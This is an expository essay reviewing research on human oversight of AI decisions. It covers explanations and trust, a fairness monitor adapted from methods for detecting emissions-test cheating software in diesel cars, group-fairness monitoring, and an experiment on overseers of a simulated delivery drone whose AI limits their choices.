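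One reply is that she is responsible for failing to check, since she knew that she was supposed to and was able to. Baum and colleagues accept that people can be indirectly responsible for harm that results from their own culpable ignorance, and Fischer and Ravizza similarly trace responsibility back to an earlier point when the person was in control. The 2024 definition has no clause for indirect responsibility. Because it is an "if and only if" definition, it would need one to make her responsible for the discrimination as well as for failing to check.

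Alternatively, one could weaken the condition. Baum and colleagues require only that a person be "in a position to know" what they are doing, and the careless overseer was in that position. The weaker condition correctly makes that overseer blameworthy, but it also counts some ineffective overseers as effective. An overseer who means well but forgets to open the explanation could also have known about the discrimination, so she would meet all four conditions although she did nothing about the risk. Effective oversight seems to require actual knowledge, while blame requires only that the person could and should have known. Because the formula uses one condition for both, adding a clause on indirect responsibility is the better repair.

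### Whether explanations improve judgement

Premise 3 is partly an empirical claim, and the evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues write only that explanations could "arguably" improve epistemic access. The research they cite includes a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly where they make an answer much easier to check. Susanne Gaube and colleagues found, also in 2023, that physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from correct advice that came with an explanation, but overseers need help most when the advice is wrong.

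*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability. This does not show that explanations improve people's judgment, because someone who trusts a system more may also check it less.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Sterz had already co-written a paper on this problem, *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021), which points to psychological studies in which explanations did not necessarily increase trust. If trust were the main purpose of explanations, this would be a reason to give up on them. Kästner and colleagues recommend that developers aim primarily for trustworthiness, to which explainability can contribute. Ideally a system would be both trustworthy and trusted, but people do not automatically trust a trustworthy system. For oversight, trustworthiness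 is clearly the better target, since an explanation that leads Herbert to trust a biased tool makes his oversight worse.

People still have to judge whether a system deserves their trust. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which Sterz also co-authored, describes how they do this with the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. The model distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. People can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, much as they might infer that someone is extraverted from their colourful clothes and talkativeness.

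The accuracy of the inference depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, and whether the person detects them and uses them correctly. April's postcode, for example, is a relevant cue if the tool gave it a lot of weight, because that suggests bias. It is available to Herbert only if the explanation mentions it. He then has to notice it and know that a postcode can reveal race. If he doesn't, he needs better training, because a longer explanation would not help him.

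The model also covers how assessments spread from one person to another. A certifier examines a system and issues a label, which becomes a cue for the company that buys the system and for the employees who use it. Schlicker and colleagues propose this as a theory and do not test it experimentally. The theory fits Herbert's case well, because a watchdog organisation had accredited the tool, which gave him good reason to believe it was unbiased. If the watchdog overlooked the bias, its mistake misleads every manager who relies on the label, and they may all be blameless for not knowing.

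## Software that helps people oversee AI decisions

Sebastian Biewer, Sterz and six other co-authors designed the monitor that warns Unica of unfair scores by adapting a method for detecting cars rigged to pass emissions tests. Saarland University's *New Journal Article Published* (2024) credits the earlier work on cheating software to Biewer, and the idea of fairness behind the monitor to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

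### Software doping

Software doping means that a manufacturer secretly adds a function that works against the user's interests. In the best-known case, the diesel emissions scandal, manufacturers equipped millions of diesel cars with illegal software over more than ten years. EU regulators checked emissions with a single test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which a car follows a fixed speed profile on rollers in a laboratory. The software could recognise the test, clean the exhaust while it lasted, and switch the cleaning off on the road.

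An outsider can catch such a car by driving a speed profile slightly different from the official one, without reading its software. A car without cheating software should emit about as much as it did in the official test. A condition called robust cleanness defines this precisely with two fixed tolerances. As long as the speed stays within one tolerance of the official profile, the emissions must stay within the other tolerance of the official result.

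Func-cleanness replaces the two tolerances with a function, so that the permitted difference in output can depend on how much the inputs differ. For a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, the condition is:

d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′))

- P is the program, and P(i) is its output for the input i.
- i is a standard input, such as the official test, and i′ is any other input.
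- d_In measures how far apart two inputs are, and d_Out how far apart two outputs are.
- f turns the distance between the inputs into the largest distance allowed between the outputs.

The program is func-clean if this holds for every standard input i and every possible input i′.

### From cheating to unfairness

Individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar outputs, is almost the same condition. No applicant is "standard", so Biewer and colleagues let i stand for each actual applicant instead. They call the result func-fairness, and the two distance measures together with f a "fairness contract".

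In an invented example, two applicants' data are 0.1 apart and f(x) = 2x, so their scores may differ by at most 0.2. If the program gives one applicant 0.3 and the other 0.8, their scores differ by 0.5, which is 0.3 more than allowed.

Dwork and colleagues' original version allowed only this simple kind of function, a constant times the distance between the inputs. Biewer and colleagues use a made-up hiring tool, which combines five marks into a score, to show why that can be too crude. When an applicant's skill mark rises from 0.19 to 0.20, it crosses a minimum requirement, and the overall score rises from 0.50 to 0.53. They consider this small jump fair, but the constant has to be about 6.7 to permit it. In a second version of the tool, applicants with skill marks of 0.13 and 0.20 get scores of 0.49 and 0.67. They consider this jump of 0.18 unfair, but a constant of 6.7 permits it too,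 because it allows these scores to differ by up to 0.21.

Their own f multiplies very small distances by 8, medium ones by 4 and large ones by 2, and then adds 0.001. It permits the first jump and forbids the second. But the allowed difference drops abruptly where the multiplier changes. Two applicants whose data are 0.01 apart may differ by 0.081 in their scores, while two who are very slightly further apart may differ by only about 0.041. They offer this function only as an illustration, and it shows that a plausible contract can easily contain a rule that nobody would defend.

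### How the monitor works

The program that Unica oversees scores applicants by the rank of their last university, their average grade and their result in a standardised test. She has to reject everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring.

The monitor checks each applicant as soon as the program has scored them:

1. It takes the applicant's data as its starting point.
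2. It changes the data to create a hypothetical applicant, and runs the scoring program on them.
3. It calculates the allowed difference between the two scores minus the actual difference. A negative result means that the program has broken the fairness contract. With the invented numbers above, the result is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.
4. It decides where to search next. If the new result is lower than the current one, the monitor continues from the new hypothetical applicant. If it is higher, the monitor may still do so, with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. These occasional steps in the wrong direction help it avoid getting stuck near a mild violation when a worse one exists elsewhere.
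5. When time runs out, it takes the lowest result it has found and divides it by the allowed difference, so that results are comparable.

Unica then sees the applicant's score, the fairness score from the last step, and the hypothetical applicant with the score the program gave them. A fairness score of 1 is the best possible and 0 is borderline. The invented case gets −0.3 / 0.2 = −1.5, so the two scores are 2.5 times as far apart as the contract allows.

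The monitor compares applicants with hypothetical people rather than with each other. Otherwise, it would detect an unfair score only if someone with the right data happened to apply in the same year. Some of these hypothetical people will be implausible and cause false alarms. Biewer and colleagues accept this because they expect a competent overseer to recognise such cases, but she cannot correct an unfair score she doesn't know about.

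### What Unica has to judge

In the story, 4,096 people apply and the monitor gives three of them a negative fairness score.

Alexa has a low score and faces rejection. A hypothetical counterpart who differs from her only in having attended the university ranked immediately below hers scores high enough to remain under consideration. Unica finds through research that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of the other university, so she has found a possible case of racial discrimination.

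John has an average score, but his counterpart has a much lower one. Unica looks at his file, finds poor grades and a test result of 13%, and rejects him. Eugene has a top score, but his counterpart has only an average one. Unica suspects the program overrated him, but she changes nothing because he would have remained a candidate anyway.

In all three cases, the alarm means that two similar people got very different scores. It does not show which score is wrong, or whether there is a good reason for the difference. Unica has to work that out, and in Alexa's case she needs a fact about the two universities that is not in the data. The monitor therefore gives her better but still incomplete epistemic access. If there are many alarms, or they form a worrying pattern, Biewer and colleagues want her to make sure that nobody uses the program until someone finds the cause.

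### Tests on two cars

The article's only experiments with real data concern two diesel cars, an Audi A6 from 2020 and its successor from 2021. The story of Unica is not an experiment. Biewer and colleagues recorded six drives with the cars on public roads and analysed five of them. They used the recordings to build a simple predictor, which estimates nitrogen oxide emissions at a given speed and acceleration by averaging what the car emitted under similar conditions. They then searched for a speed profile that stayed within 15 km/h of the official cycle but led to very different emissions, making up to 3,000 attempts per search.

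| Nitrogen oxides, in mg per km | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted emissions in the official cycle | 86 | 9 |
| Tolerance | 88 | 40 |
| Resulting limit | 174 | 49 |
| Highest predicted emissions found | 182 | 11 |

The article gives the first limit as 172, apparently by mistake, since its other figures imply 174. The search found a violation for the 2020 car by either figure. It came nowhere near one for the 2021 car, even after 100 runs.

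These are predictions, because the team left driving the suspicious profile in the real car to future work. A confirmed violation would show that emissions rose more than the chosen tolerance allows, but it would not prove that Audi cheated, and an engineer would still have to find the cause. The researchers could base the tolerance for cars on official limits. They set it at 88 mg, the difference between the 80 mg allowed in the laboratory and the 168 mg allowed on the road for cars of that age. No regulation, however, sets how far apart the scores of two similar doctoral applicants may be.

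### "Taming the AI Monster"

In *Taming the AI Monster*, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), who again include Sterz, re-present the monitor for a computer science symposium and describe their own paper as "low in genuine originality". The paper omits the car experiments and adds no new ones. It begins with the overseer's lack of knowledge and refers to the version of the AI Act that Parliament adopted in March 2024, whereas the earlier preprint had to rely on drafts.

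It also renames func-fairness "individual fairness", but warns that the formula is only a way of measuring individual fairness, and works properly only if the contract reflects what makes two people relevantly similar. With an unsuitable contract, an unfair program could still satisfy the formula.

Both papers argue that using a tool like the monitor is legally required if effective oversight is impossible without it. This is a plausible reading of a law that requires effective oversight, but the condition is strict. A university could reply that having a second person read borderline applications would be as effective, or that the tool does not yet work in practice.

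### Limits of the monitor

Biewer and colleagues don't recommend a particular contract for fairness and call the choice an open problem. If the contract treats neighbouring places in the university ranking as far apart, the program can score Alexa and her counterpart very differently without Unica getting an alarm. A provider who wants few alarms could choose an f that allows large differences in scores, so it matters who sets the contract and whether anyone independent reviews it.

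The monitor also detects only unfairness that the program introduces. Unfairness can arise earlier, in society or in the data, and later, when a person interprets the output or makes the decision. If a hiring tool's input data lists parental leave as unemployment, the monitor does not detect the error. It also misses cases where a program discriminates by treating relevantly different people alike.

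Unfairness between groups is outside its scope as well, though Biewer and colleagues suggest logging its results to see whether some groups trigger more alarms than others. *FairMon*, by another team in Saarbrücken (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues), describes software they built to plot differences between groups over time and raise an alarm when those differences exceed a threshold. They ran it on real data, including decisions about content in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automation handled over 90% of the Italian and English cases throughout the month, but often less than 80% of the German ones. Such a graph can reveal a pattern that no single case shows, but Unica could not use it to identify which applicant to look at again.

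A negative score proves that the program has broken the contract, but the search may have missed a violation, so a positive score does not prove that the program has kept it. Biewer and colleagues warn that users could take the absence of an alarm as proof of fairness and trust the program too much.

The published algorithm makes this worse. It first compares the applicant with themselves, and it keeps whichever comparison has the smallest margin before the division in step 5. With the paper's example of f, the margin of that first comparison is 0.001, and dividing it by the allowed difference, also 0.001, gives a perfect score of 1. Suppose the search then finds someone whose score differs by 0.19 where the contract allows 0.20. This is close to a violation, but the margin of 0.01 is larger than 0.001, so the monitor discards the comparison and still reports a 1. Searching for the lowest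 score after the division would solve the problem.

Finally, applicants who saw their hypothetical counterparts could game the system by adjusting their own data to get a better score, so Biewer and colleagues suggest that it might be reasonable to limit access to the results. Limiting access would also deny Alexa the evidence she needs to contest her rejection. A university could reduce this conflict by releasing the comparison only after its decision, when the applicant can no longer change the application.

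It is unknown whether the monitor helps overseers. Biewer and colleagues call their fairness example a toy and do not claim that the monitor is ready for use. They planned a study in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. The publication list on Sterz's Saarland University page, which runs to 2025, does not include such a study. However, a study by her co-authors alone would not appear there.

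### An experiment on restricted choices

Sterz co-authored an experiment that put people in the role of overseer, but it tested a different kind of support. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when an AI system limits the actions an overseer can take. The team recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Ten seconds before the end, a sound announced an emergency, such as strong wind or a low battery. The participant then had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. Depending on the participant's group, the simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the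 tenth round, every action led to a crash, and the researchers left that round out when they calculated accuracy.

Participants with a single option made more correct decisions than each of the other groups, and made them faster. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six options did. Both gaps grew over the rounds. The number of options had no significant effect on motivation, but the researchers measured motivation with a single statement about having fun, after participants had spent only about ten minutes using the system.

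The gain in accuracy follows from the design, because a participant whose only button is the right one can fail only by not pressing it. If the AI had been wrong, that participant would have had no way to save the drone. Faas and colleagues acknowledge this and add that AI recommendations are rarely near-perfect in practice. Restricting choices may still help when people keep several options. *Give Me a Choice* found no significant difference in accuracy between two, four and six options, but the title of another team's study, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), reports a benefit.

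Among participants with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous made more correct decisions, about 5 percentage points more for each additional point on the seven-point scale. This may not mean that autonomy improves performance, because participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control. People who found the task more meaningful or more fun took slightly longer to decide but were no more accurate.

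The participants were not drone experts, and nothing real was at stake. Every video ended in an emergency, whereas a real overseer may wait hours for one. The loss of autonomy could have worse effects in a permanent job. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who mainly entered data into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to regain influence over the outcome.

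Participants felt clearly more autonomous with just two options than with one. Faas and colleagues see an ethical danger in this, because an employer could offer overseers trivial choices just to make them feel in control. These overseers might be more content with their work but would have no more causal power than before.
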